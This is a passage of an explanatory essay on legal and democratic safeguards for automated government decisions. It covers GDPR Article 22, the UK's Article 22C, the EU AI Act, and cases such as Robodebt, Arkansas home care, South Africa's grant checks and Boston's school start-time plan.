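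But a decision can go wrong even when it involves no discretion. Conticelli discusses a hypothetical restaurant owner, Mrs Ratatouille, based on a real Dutch case. She applies for a pandemic bonus on a government website and is found ineligible. She is given no reason and cannot correct or resubmit the form. The criteria are fixed, so a limit on automating discretion might not help her. She may have mistyped a number. She needs a right to correct the facts, which German law provides separately by requiring an agency to consider relevant facts that a person raises and that the automated process would miss.

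### The right to ask for a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Governments rely mostly on the last exception. Regulators enforce the article, and *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects it with an €825 million fine for Uber.

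The word "solely" leaves an obvious loophole, which the EU's Court of Justice narrowed in December 2023. A German lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had nobody to question about the score, because the lender did not know how it was calculated and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it.

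The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office that acts on a fraud score from another agency. But it would be hard to prove how strongly the office relies on the score, because its officials might have reached the same decisions without it. The judge in Dane County, for example, usually made the decision the algorithm recommended even without seeing the recommendation.

Britain has since replaced Article 22 with a more permissive rule. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". It took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not cover earlier decisions. The UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) now contains Article 22C, which requires an organisation that makes a significant decision by automated means to

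- give the person information about the decision
- let the person make representations about it
- let the person obtain human intervention
- let the person contest it.

Suppose software stops Priya's housing benefit on Monday. Under the old rule, the agency could let software make that decision only if one of the exceptions applied. Under the new rule, the agency generally does not need an exception, but Priya can ask on Tuesday for a person to review the decision. This is a right to review rather than an override, because the decision has already taken effect. If a claimant is too ill or confused to ask, the software's decision stands.

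The stricter approach still applies to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. A fully automated decision that uses such data requires explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest. This is especially important for government because a disability benefit can hardly be assessed without health data.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

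The British safeguards apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft guide from the data protection regulator, the person involved should review the decision while the outcome can still change, and have the discretion and authority to change it. They should also have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data and factors into account.

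The person has to do this in every case. The table applies the draft to four invented arrangements.

| Arrangement | Is the involvement meaningful? |
|---|---|
| A clerk types in the form and the computer decides | No, because the clerk only supplies data |
| An officer checks a random tenth of decisions before they go out | Only in the tenth that the officer checks |
| An officer reads every file but must accept the computer's answer | No, because the officer has no authority to change it |
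| A trained officer reads every file and can change the answer | Yes, if the officer really considers each case |

Designing the system does not count either, because designers do their work before anyone applies. The discretion that moved from caseworkers to programmers in the Dutch student grants office would therefore not satisfy the British test.

The draft is less clear about fixed rules. It suggests that a system is not making its own decision when it only applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. An agency might argue that the same is true of a program that applies a fixed table of speeding fines. If that is right, the driver would lose the Article 22C safeguards, even though the draft lists fines among decisions with a legal effect.

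The test may change. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced that the Information Commission had taken over on 30 September. In November the Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Article 22D also lets a minister declare, with Parliament's approval, that human involvement in a given type of case is or is not meaningful. A government that wanted faster decisions could use this power to declare that a fairly quick check is meaningful.

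### When a machine advises and a person signs

Priya can lose these safeguards because an official took part. Suppose a fraud score flags her claim, and a trained officer spends ten minutes on the file, sees no reason to disagree and stops the payment. The officer's involvement probably counts as meaningful, in which case Article 22C does not apply. Priya may still have an ordinary appeal and general privacy rights, but not the Article 22C rights to information about an automated decision and to contest it. Yet the score may have influenced the result almost as much as if the software had decided alone.

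An older doctrine covers some of this gap. In 1976 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against an education secretary who had tried to force Tameside council to go ahead with a school reorganisation. It held that decision-makers must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* treats this "duty of inquiry" as part of the general requirement that public bodies act rationally. The duty applies whether or not software is involved, so an agency cannot avoid it by having a person sign the decision.

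The argument is that an officer who relies on a score must find out enough about it to know whether it deserves that reliance. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making*, a law firm's guide for councils, warns that an authority may be in difficulty if it cannot explain the origin, relevance or quality of its key data. Sales offers a useful list of what courts should expect the human to have considered:

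- whether the inputs have a justifiable link to the purpose of the decision
- how accurately the system performs in actual use
- how important the factors are that it leaves out
- how uncertain the causal connection is between the inputs and the prediction.

If Priya's score rose because she had changed address three times, her officer should know that the model treats moves as a warning sign, and should ask why she moved. If she was escaping a violent partner, the moves are not evidence of fraud.

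The duty may be stricter when more is at stake. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a 2025 High Court case about immigration detention. The case suggests that when there is initial evidence that someone has a severe mental illness, the Home Secretary must inquire more thoroughly before detaining them than lawyers had thought. A caseworker could hardly meet that standard by accepting a tool's recommendation to detain.

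But the Tameside duty does not give Priya everything Article 22C would have. Courts usually let the agency decide how far to inquire, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiry sufficient. Priya also has to know that a score existed before her lawyer can ask what the officer knew about it. In France, according to Ferrari Zumbini, a public body must tell people when it has based an individual decision on automated processing, and must supply the rules behind it on request.

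### Oversight by design

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act places duties on both the companies that build a system and the agencies that use it. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems, including those that assess eligibility for essential public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires agencies to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

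Article 14 addresses a weakness in the other laws, since an official's legal power is of little use if the software makes it impractical. But the article covers only what overseers are able to do. An agency could buy a system that is easy to override, give each officer four minutes per case, and still find that officers accept almost every recommendation. The article also doesn't entitle a claimant to demand an override.

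The Act also leaves out much of the software that governments use, because it does not treat a program as AI if it only carries out rules that people alone have defined. Conticelli questions for this reason whether the website that refused Mrs Ratatouille counts as AI. An agency could therefore face stricter design rules for a model that recommends refusals than for a fixed program that issues them without human involvement.

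Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would start to apply in fields such as public benefits on 2 August 2026. Ferrari Zumbini notes that on 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to both the Act and the GDPR. For benefits systems, the proposal would postpone the duties until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The reason for the delay is partly efficiency, because makers and agencies would otherwise have to comply before the technical standards were ready.

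### How courts weigh efficiency

In the United States, courts compare the value of a safeguard with its cost. The leading case is *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the government had stopped a man's disability payments before giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court said that courts should consider three factors:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedure, and how much another safeguard would probably reduce it
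- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the safeguard would require.

Eldridge lost. The court thought a hearing after the payments stopped was enough, partly because disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need. He could also recover the missed payments if he won that hearing, although the process took more than a year.

The court did not turn the factors into a formula, but a simple calculation shows how they interact. Suppose an algorithm cuts people's home care by an amount worth $200 a week, and 10% of the cuts are wrong. A nurse could check each cut in advance for $100 and would catch three quarters of the mistakes. The check would delay every cut by a week. If an appeal takes w weeks and nobody can make up for the missed care afterwards, then for each case

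value of the check = 0.10 × 0.75 × $200 × w = $15 × w

cost of the check = $100 + 0.90 × $200 = $280

The second part of the cost is the extra week of care for people whose cuts were correct. If an appeal takes 26 weeks, the check is worth $390 and the agency should provide it. If an appeal takes eight weeks, the check is worth only $120. The check's value equals its cost when an appeal takes about 19 weeks, so a government that wants to cut people's care without a prior check has to offer them a quick appeal afterwards.

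The value of the check also depends on what the nurse may correct. If half of the mistakes come from wrong data and half from the formula, and the nurse may correct only the data, the value falls to $7.50 for each week of the appeal. The agency should then provide the check only if appeals take more than about 37 weeks. The check looks like a waste of money because the agency has taken away the nurse's power to override the formula. Testing the formula might be a better option. A $300,000 test covering 10,000 people would cost $30 per person and could prevent the same mistake in every case.

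This method makes the government justify its claims about cost, but it leaves out anything that is hard to price. A missed week of care counts as $200 even if the person cannot get out of bed that week. Sales adds that people value being heard by another person, who can acknowledge what the decision means to them. For that reason, a hearing can be worthwhile even if it rarely changes the result.

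Conticelli reports that Italian courts regard algorithms as consistent with the constitutional principle of sound administration because algorithms make public bodies more efficient. In 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, considered software that had assigned some teachers to posts in distant provinces. It accepted that automation was useful for such a large task, but required the ministry to make the algorithm's rules understandable and open to full review by a judge. In another ruling that year, it said that a person must be able to check the automated result and confirm or reject it.

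Italy's Law 132/2025 makes efficiency an aim that agencies must pursue. Ferrari Zumbini quotes its instruction to use AI "for the purpose of increasing efficiency", shortening procedures, and providing more and better services. The law also requires agencies to make the operation of AI understandable and its use traceable, and it leaves responsibility for each decision with a person. It has no rule for resolving conflicts between these aims. Officials who reject many AI results will slow down the procedures the law is meant to speed up, but if they accept every result, they may be responsible only in name.

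### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was supposed to find people who had been overpaid benefits. It compared benefit records with annual income from the tax office and often spread that income evenly over the year. For example, someone might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. Their $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight over the whole year. The system would count $1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits and demand money back, even though the person had correctly reported earning nothing in those fortnights.

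The government began using this method in mid-2015 and moved to a largely automated version in 2016. People could appeal to a tribunal, but it corrected only 0.05% of the debts, according to Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Automated States* (2023). They write that review failed because the government "gamed it". The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions and the government did not appeal against those it lost, so one person's win set no precedent for others with the same false debt.

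In November 2019, in a test case in the Federal Court, the government conceded that averaging alone could not establish a debt. It began to repay people in July 2020, and a class action later brought the total cost to about A$1.8 billion. The judge who approved the settlement called the scheme a "shameful chapter". A more careful procedure could have been simple. Bednarz and Zalnieriute contrast Robodebt with a Swedish student welfare programme in which case officers explained the figures and let people correct them immediately.

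### Home care in Arkansas

Until January 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their judgement to decide how many hours of home care each disabled person needed. The state then replaced this with an algorithm that sorted people into levels according to their answers to an assessment. Many lost a large part of their care, and one woman with cerebral palsy went from 56 hours a week to 32. As in Australia's aged care programme, the nurse who met the person could no longer change the result.

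Several people sued with the help of a legal aid organisation. In early 2017 a state judge temporarily stopped the department from using the algorithm to set their hours. In May 2018 the same court struck down the rule that had introduced the algorithm, because the department had not given the public proper notice of the change. The ruling did not rest on the algorithm being inaccurate or on a right to a nurse's judgement, so the state could adopt another algorithm if it followed the correct procedure. Procedural grounds like this are often quicker to prove because the court does not have to work out how many hours anybody needs.

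### South Africa's social relief grant

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020. New regulations in April 2022 required people to apply online and made the automated check of their bank accounts decisive if it conflicted with other records. The regulations also lowered the income limit. Within a month, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, according to the High Court's judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025).

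The bank check counted any deposit as income, and by the time of the case the monthly limit was R624. If a woman's sister sent her R700 to buy medicine for their mother, the system would treat her as earning too much for the R370 grant. Government databases caused further mistakes because they often listed people as employed or as students when they no longer were. The campaigners who brought the case cited a 2021 research estimate that the checks had wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports the campaigners' claim that 99% of appeals failed. People could not submit new evidence on appeal.

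The government's defence was largely about efficiency. It said online applications were quick and simple, and that refitting offices for a slower method would be unreasonable. It added that people without a smartphone could borrow one from a relative or, in rural areas, from their chief. The Treasury called the bank check an "invaluable reform" because no other method could verify incomes as reliably on such a scale. It also noted that the law gives it a veto over grant regulations, which in this case protected the budget.

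Judge Twala accepted that a large programme needs protection against fraud and error. But he held that this protection must be reasonable, and that the government may not save money by using it to exclude eligible people. The government had estimated that 18.3 million people qualified but had budgeted for only 10.5 million. He found the online-only rule and the automated bank check unconstitutional. He did not set a new amount for the grant, because he considered that a matter for the government, but he ordered the government to produce a plan for increasing the amount.

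The judgment separates two kinds of saving that an agency's accounts can easily combine. Suppose 100 eligible people apply for the grant. An automated check costs R5 per person and wrongly rejects 30 of them, while a check by an official costs R50 per person and wrongly rejects five. In the first month, automation saves R4,500 in administration and R9,250 in grants to the 25 additional people it wrongly rejects. Only the R4,500 is an efficiency gain, because the agency owes the R9,250 to people who qualify.

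The same judge allowed the government to appeal, saying that the case deserved the higher court's attention, as Damons (2025) reports in *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to *South Africa* (Damons, 2026). The grant now pays 8 million people R370 a month, which costs about R36 billion a year. The R139 billion is not the cost of human decisions, because the High Court also ordered the government to raise the grant and the income limit.

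The appeal judges asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online. They also heard from the Global Center on AI Governance, which joined the case to explain the risks of automated decisions, according to Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026). *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had not ruled by 25 November. The government has put its plan for a permanent income support policy on hold until the court rules.

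### Does the law come too late?

A common objection to relying on courts is that they act only after the damage is done. The three cases give it considerable support.

| System | Harm began | First ruling or concession in court | Remedy for everyone affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Mid-2015 | November 2019, after more than 4 years | Refunds from July 2020, after about 5 years |
| Arkansas home care | January 2016 | Early 2017, after about 1 year, for the people who sued | May 2018, after 2 years and 4 months |
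| South African grant | April 2022 | January 2025, after 2 years and 9 months | None by late November 2026, after 4 years and 7 months |

An appeal normally suspends a South African court's order, so winning in the High Court did not by itself give anyone a grant. A remedy that arrives years late also does less good. The government can refund a false debt with interest, but a payment in 2027 cannot buy the food someone needed in 2022, and it is too late to provide the bath that an Arkansas nurse would have approved in 2016.

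These are famous cases, and they probably took longer than most. Earlier challenges to the South African grant were resolved much faster. In June 2020, a month after the grant began, a court struck down a rule that excluded asylum seekers. In June 2022 the campaign group Black Sash challenged the reduced income limit, and by August the government had agreed to raise it to R624. Those faults were visible in the rules themselves. The later case took far more evidence because it concerned how the databases and bank checks worked in practice, and the government contested it.

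English courts would have similar trouble with a complex system. Sales explains that courts reviewing official decisions usually work from written evidence, without experts, cross-examination or orders to disclose documents. Someone challenging an algorithm may need all three and has only a short time to bring the claim. A court can move faster if the agency already has test results, training manuals and a record of the reasons for its design choices.

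The objection is therefore a good reason not to depend on courts alone, but the delays also strengthen the legal case for a human check beforehand. In the *Mathews* calculation, a nurse's check was worth its cost if an appeal took more than about 19 weeks. The first people to get relief in Arkansas waited about a year. With a wait that long, the same check would be worth $780, almost three times its cost.

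## Public deliberation and the argument over who should settle the conflict

Parents in Boston took about two weeks to stop a plan produced by a solver, before it had affected any pupils, whereas courts took years to stop Robodebt. The parents had no legal right to refuse the plan and relied on political pressure, so the case is a good test of what a collective veto can and cannot do.

### Boston's school start times

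In 2017 Boston's 125 public schools began at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 so that one bus could serve several schools each morning. According to Boston.com's *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), 73% of secondary pupils started at or before 8 a.m., which American paediatricians consider too early for teenagers. A third of elementary pupils got out after 4 p.m., and some walked home in the dark. Parents and staff told the district they preferred a start between 8:00 and 8:30.

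A hypothetical example shows why the district couldn't give it to everyone. One bus serves a high school and two elementary schools, A and B.

| Schedule | High school | School A | School B | Buses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 7:30 | 8:30 | 9:30 | 1 |
| High school swaps with A | 8:30 | 7:30 | 9:30 | 1 |
| High school swaps with B | 9:30 | 8:30 | 7:30 | 1 |
| All three move | 9:30 | 7:30 | 8:30 | 1 |
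| Only the high school moves | 8:30 | 8:30 | 9:30 | 2 |
| Everyone starts at 8:30 | 8:30 | 8:30 | 8:30 | 3 |

Suppose the district wants the high school to start after 8:00, no elementary school to start at 9:30, and no extra bus. Only two schedules meet these goals, the swap with B and the one in which all three schools move. Both move the high school by two hours and give an elementary school the 7:30 slot. A solver given only these goals will return one of these schedules despite the disruption, because none of the goals penalizes change.

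Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, built the real solver. It weighed bus costs, teenagers' sleep, early dismissal for young children, special education needs, and an equal distribution of good start times among racial groups. Its plan would have raised the share of secondary pupils starting after 8 a.m. from 27% to over 94%, and cut the share of elementary pupils dismissed after 4 p.m. from 33% to 15%. Doing so would have changed start times at 84% of schools, and moved them by two hours or more at 17 elementary schools.

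Law professor Ellen Goodman's essay *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) puts the savings Boston eventually gave up at as much as $15 million. The district did keep the team's new routing plan, which cut nearly 50 bus routes and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year. That is about $60,000 to $100,000 per route, which is roughly what it would cost to spare a school by adding a bus.

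The district held 17 community meetings, and with its other outreach it reached about 10,000 people. But as Goodman explains, these consultations did not effectively show families how their own schedules would change. A parent could favour more sleep for teenagers without knowing that a six-year-old would then have to be at school by 7:15.

The school committee approved the plan unanimously on 6 December 2017. When families saw the new times, thousands signed a petition, and five city councillors asked the district to reconsider. Michelle Wu, the council president, said she would vote against the schools' budget if the plan went ahead. Some families would have had children on three different bus schedules, and others would have had to pay for hours of extra childcare. The district called ten more meetings. At one of them, reported in the Dorchester Reporter's *Outcry over start times at BPS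 meeting in Mattapan*, a teacher complained that her school's start time would move from 7:30 to 9:30 against the wishes of most of its staff and parents. The school would then let out at 4 p.m., the kind of late dismissal the plan was supposed to reduce.

On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the new times. GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017) quotes his explanation that they had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

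### Who was the plan fair to?

Chang had defended the plan as fairer than the old schedule. According to his figures, reported in GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017), 10% of white pupils started before 8:00, compared with 31% of Black pupils and 27% of Latino pupils. The plan would have made the shares equal among elementary pupils, but by raising them to just under half in every group, including the groups it was meant to help. The plan looks more favorable when pupils of all ages are counted, because teenagers gained so much. About 54% of all pupils in each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00.

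The Boston branch of the civil rights organisation NAACP and two other groups rejected the district's definition of fairness. Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times* argues that parents of colour more often have low-wage jobs with fixed hours, so an equal timetable change burdens them more. It also says that more than two thirds of Black and Latino elementary pupils would start before 8:00 or after 9:00.

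This complicates a popular explanation of the protest. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito, an MIT professor, describes a photograph of the protesting parents, nearly all of them white, in a school system where about 15% of families are white. Ito had signed a newspaper article against the plan, but after meeting its designers he came to think it was better for most people than the existing schedule. The photograph is good evidence that the protesters were unrepresentative, but it does little to show that they were the only people with reason to object.

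The protest also stopped the whole package, including the later high school starts that the civil rights groups still supported. Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Re-evaluation of Bell Times* expressed the hope that a delay would let the district introduce them with less disruption. Wu had suggested limiting changes to one hour a year, which would have allowed a compromise. In the example above, the high school could swap with A in the first year and with B in the second. After two years, every school would have reached the "all three move" schedule, with no extra bus and no change of more than an hour in either year.

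Ito believes that families would have accepted the plan if they had understood what it was for. Goodman thinks better explanations might have helped, but allows that too many people may have found the change unacceptable however well the district explained it. If so, the remedy was an objective that gave more weight to stability, which she notes would have meant less equity. Nobody can tell from one failed plan which of them is right. The district could have found out by publishing draft times before the vote, along with a second version that limited how far any school's time could move.

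### Green's case for approval before adoption

Boston's parents had to organise their veto after the committee had voted, whereas Ben Green would build public approval into the process from the start. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he bases this argument on a survey of 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings that call for human oversight, and he finds a weakness in each of the three approaches they take.

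| What the policy does | Number of policies | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | An agency can avoid the rule by adding a token signature |
| Stresses that officials keep their discretion | 14 | Officials tend to override the wrong results |
| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 | No policy gives a standard for what is meaningful |

Ten of the 14 policies in the middle row concern risk tools in criminal justice and child welfare that had already drawn criticism. Northpointe, which developed a widely used criminal risk score, acknowledged that the score could be wrong and said that staff should override it when appropriate. This advice protects defendants only if staff can tell when the score is wrong.

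Green's main empirical claim is that people generally can't oversee algorithms effectively. He cites London police officers who, when supervising a live facial recognition system, judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. The evidence on overrides is more mixed than his conclusion. He acknowledges that the Allegheny hotline staff caught many faulty scores, and the judge in Dane County did better than the tool. But a legislature that requires human oversight everywhere assumes that all officials will do as well as these did. The British draft guidance has since described meaningful involvement in more detail, but it leaves open whether the reviews improve decisions.

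He also argues that oversight policies make bad systems easier to adopt. An agency can answer criticism of a risk score by pointing out that an official has the final say. If a decision turns out badly, the blame falls on that official and not on the managers who bought the score or the company that sold it.

Green would still allow algorithms and human review, but he proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a high-stakes decision. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it would have to produce evidence that the oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then have to publish the justification, and could not use the system until the public had reviewed and approved it. An algorithm that violates fundamental rights should be rejected at the first stage, regardless of who supervises it.

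Coglianese and Lai also want agencies to compare a system with the alternative before adopting it, so the disagreement is mainly about what to do while the evidence is missing. Under Green's rule the agency keeps its existing process, and the people who make decisions now may be worse than the software. Suppose staff make 100,000 decisions a year and get 12% of them wrong. New software would get 9% wrong if it works and 20% wrong if it is faulty, and a faulty system would run for three years before anyone stopped it. A year-long review that always detects a fault costs 3,000 avoidable errors if the software is good, and prevents 24,000 if it is faulty. With q as the chance of a fault, the review is worthwhile if

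24,000 × q > 3,000 × (1 − q)

This holds when q is above about 11%, or above 20% if the review would detect only half of faulty systems. A new system for awarding disability benefits could easily carry that much risk, while a program that sorts incoming mail probably doesn't, and its mistakes are easier to reverse.

Boston also shows a gap in the proposal, because approval means little unless the people affected can see their own results first and can hold the approving body to account. The school committee approved the plan in public with no votes against, which would have satisfied a loosely written approval rule. But it voted before most families knew what the plan meant for them. Education Next's *Not So Apolitical, After All* notes that the mayor appointed the committee's members, and that a year later the city council held a hearing on whether to elect them instead.

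### Juries, voting models and a spreadsheet

Open meetings are only one way to consult the public, and they favour people with free evenings and strong feelings. Ito recommends deliberative polling, in which a statistically representative group of residents debates a policy over several days. A random sample of 200 Boston families would have included about 30 white families, matching their share of the school population. It would also have included about 27 families from the 17 elementary schools that faced the largest changes, assuming all schools were the same size. The designers would have heard from these families before the vote.

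Two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members sitting for five days, tried a similar method on automated decisions in 2019. Van der Veer and colleagues report in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021) that the jurors had to choose between more accurate systems and ones that could explain their results. They generally preferred accuracy for medical uses, such as diagnosing strokes, but more often valued an explanation at least as highly as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice. The Information Commissioner's Office, which had helped commission the juries, drew on their findings in guidance on explaining AI decisions, though influencing a regulator's general advice is easier than persuading an agency to change a system it has already paid for.

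WeBuildAI, a method that Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described in 2019, builds people's views into the software. They worked with a Pittsburgh charity that delivers surplus food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of how they thought the charity should choose among possible recipients, for example by comparing pairs of them. For every new donation, the models rank the recipients, and a voting rule called a Borda count combines the rankings by giving points for each place. If the choice is between a nearby food bank, a distant one in a very poor area and one in between, each gets two points for every model that ranks it first and one for every model that ranks it second.

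| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | Near | Middling | Distant |
| Volunteer | Near | Middling | Distant |
| Recipient | Distant | Middling | Near |
| Staff | Middling | Distant | Near |

The middle food bank wins with five points, against four for the near one and three for the distant one, although the near one has the most first-place votes. Participants felt that their models represented their beliefs, and the researchers found that the method improved the distribution of food. It also revealed inconsistencies in the staff's own decisions. But everyone involved wanted to give food away. A benefits agency and the claimants it suspects of fraud have less in common, and a Borda count gives none of them a veto, so one group can lose every vote, as the distant food bank's supporters could.

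San Francisco offers the closest comparison with Boston, because two of the same researchers worked on the same problem there. A 2019 California law required most high schools to start no earlier than 8:30, and the city's public schools had as many as 18 different start times. UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, where Delarue now teaches, reports that the district asked for help in December 2020. The team used a simpler estimate of bus costs, which let the solver produce a schedule in tens of seconds instead of Boston's 30 minutes. This time they narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand good schedules rather than trying to find the best one. Officials could then tick boxes in a spreadsheet to add conditions and see which schedules remained.

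Delarue, Lian and Martin's *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* attributes the gain to two teams having to wait for each other less often. If officials must send every new idea to the researchers and wait a week for an answer, 20 ideas take 20 weeks. With the spreadsheet, they can try all 20 in an afternoon. They are then more likely to discover a condition they had not thought to mention, such as letting nearby elementary schools finish at the same time so that teachers can train together. The final San Francisco schedule did this for many schools.

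The district announced its new start times in April 2021, changed them at all 133 schools and saved more than $5 million a year. In a survey the next year, most of the elementary school families and staff who replied approved, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from an association for operations research. That is a much better result than Boston's, but the spreadsheet doesn't fully explain it. State law had ruled out leaving high schools as they were, and the pandemic had closed the buildings, so families had to rebuild their routines anyway. Officials, not parents, tried out the schedules, so San Francisco is stronger evidence that officials should explore options for themselves than that the public should.

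Boston later gave an outside group a role too. The City of Boston's *Next Steps to Build on Boston Public Schools Transportation Progress Announcement*, from spring 2025, describes a rule that the schools' Transportation Advisory Council designed and unanimously recommended. If a pupil doesn't ride the bus for ten school days in a row, without notice, staff contact the family and then remove the pupil from the route. The family can keep the place if the pupil starts riding again, or get it back later. The district expected to remove almost 1,000 pupils. The rule saves money and lets each family reverse the result. This was much easier to allow than in 2017, because giving one child a seat does not change another school's start time.

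By then almost all of Boston's schools started at 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30, which let most buses make three runs each morning. Mayor Michelle Wu announced this progress.

### The case for relying on design

Coglianese and Lai give three main reasons to trust a well-designed system over the judgement of individual officials, one of which is that an agency can correct a shared algorithm once instead of retraining many people. This is true of the repair itself, but the repair may be the quickest part of correcting an error. Robodebt's designers could have removed income averaging in an afternoon, but the government took years to concede that it was unlawful. Somebody has to notice an error, report it and persuade the people in charge to act, and officials who see individual cases are well placed to start that process. An agency that takes away their override should at least keep a way for them to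 report wrong results.

Coglianese and Lai also argue that human officials make mistakes because they get tired, forget things and look for evidence that confirms what they already think. They cite estimates that machine learning could help inspectors find up to 600% more violations of water pollution rules, and could reduce the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42% without increasing crime. These are projections, and the bail estimate depends on guessing how jailed people would have behaved if released. Still, choosing factories to inspect at random is easy to improve on.

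Their evidence about groups is a problem for both sides. They describe how people in groups suppress dissent, leave the work to others and can exaggerate each other's biases. One of their examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after tired managers, under pressure from one another, approved a launch in cold weather. A public meeting, a citizens' jury or the committee that chooses a system's objective can go wrong in the same way. An advocate of deliberation has to explain how a good chair or a random sample would prevent this. An advocate of automation has a similar problem, because a system that is unaffected by a caseworker's tiredness still repeats the committee's mistakes in every decision.

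Their third reason is consistency, and the example of the Harris County magistrates supports it well. But it is hard to decide which cases are similar. Boston's plan treated racial groups alike by giving them equal shares of early starts. The NAACP thought a family that could not change its working hours was in a different position from one that could. A solver would have applied either definition of similarity with perfect consistency, but it could not have chosen between them.

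Coglianese and Lai argue that automation is accountable as long as the operators who define its objectives act responsibly and answer to the public. Their argument for design therefore assumes that the political process works, which their opponents doubt.

### The case for relying on public process

Most people on both sides would agree that choosing an objective is a political act. It is harder to decide how much detail the public has to settle. A legislature can reasonably say "start high schools later" and leave the rest to experts, since voters cannot debate every number in a program. But in Boston almost everyone agreed with the general aim, and the conflict was over details such as whether a school's start time could move by two hours. A sensible rule would be to go back to the public whenever a technical choice changes who bears a large loss.

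People also need reasons that they can contest. Goodman suggests that agencies should require a "due process tool" when they buy an algorithm. A parent could use it to request an 8:30 start at one school and see which other schools' start times would have to change and what it would cost. This would be more useful than a general statement about efficiency and would let parents find mistakes, though it might not make them agree. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) calls the dispute "a fundamentally human conflict" and suggests that the algorithm made it worse by making the choices stark. Before the solver, a family with a good start time did not have to know that another family had a bad one as a result. Some people will defend their position harder once they can see the trade-off. That is a drawback of openness, but an agency has no claim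 to people's consent if it avoids the problem by keeping them ignorant.

Deliberation is slow, which is a stronger objection to using it for individual decisions than for general rules. San Francisco chose its timetable in about four months. No jury could consider each of the thousands of benefit claims that arrive in a week, so the public can at most decide what officials may do with them.

The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025), by the law professor Michael Livermore, makes the most ambitious argument for process, which is that liberal democracy depends on friction within government. Officials argue with their superiors, delay orders they oppose and demand justifications, and this slows a government that wants to do something hasty or tyrannical. Software that carries out every order at once removes this protection. Livermore uses "algocracy" for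 a state in which algorithms support human institutions, and "algoarchy" for one in which people no longer have places where they can resist. On this view, a better algorithm does not help, because the danger grows as the software becomes more efficient and harder to refuse.

The American detention tool fits this account well, because the agency did not have to persuade its officers one at a time. The officers all kept the power to override the tool, which supports Livermore's point that a human in the loop is not enough. He says isolated workers who click "approve" are only formally in control. Real resistance requires colleagues to consult, superiors who will listen and some protection for people who say no.

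But officials can also resist orders they should obey. The same immigration officers had overridden well over half of the tool's recommendations to release people. Judges in Kentucky departed from a lenient default more often when the defendant was Black. The Dutch officials once gave girls smaller student grants, using the kind of local discretion that a computer later took away. This resistance protects people from a bad government only if officials resist bad orders more than good ones, and being an official doesn't guarantee that.

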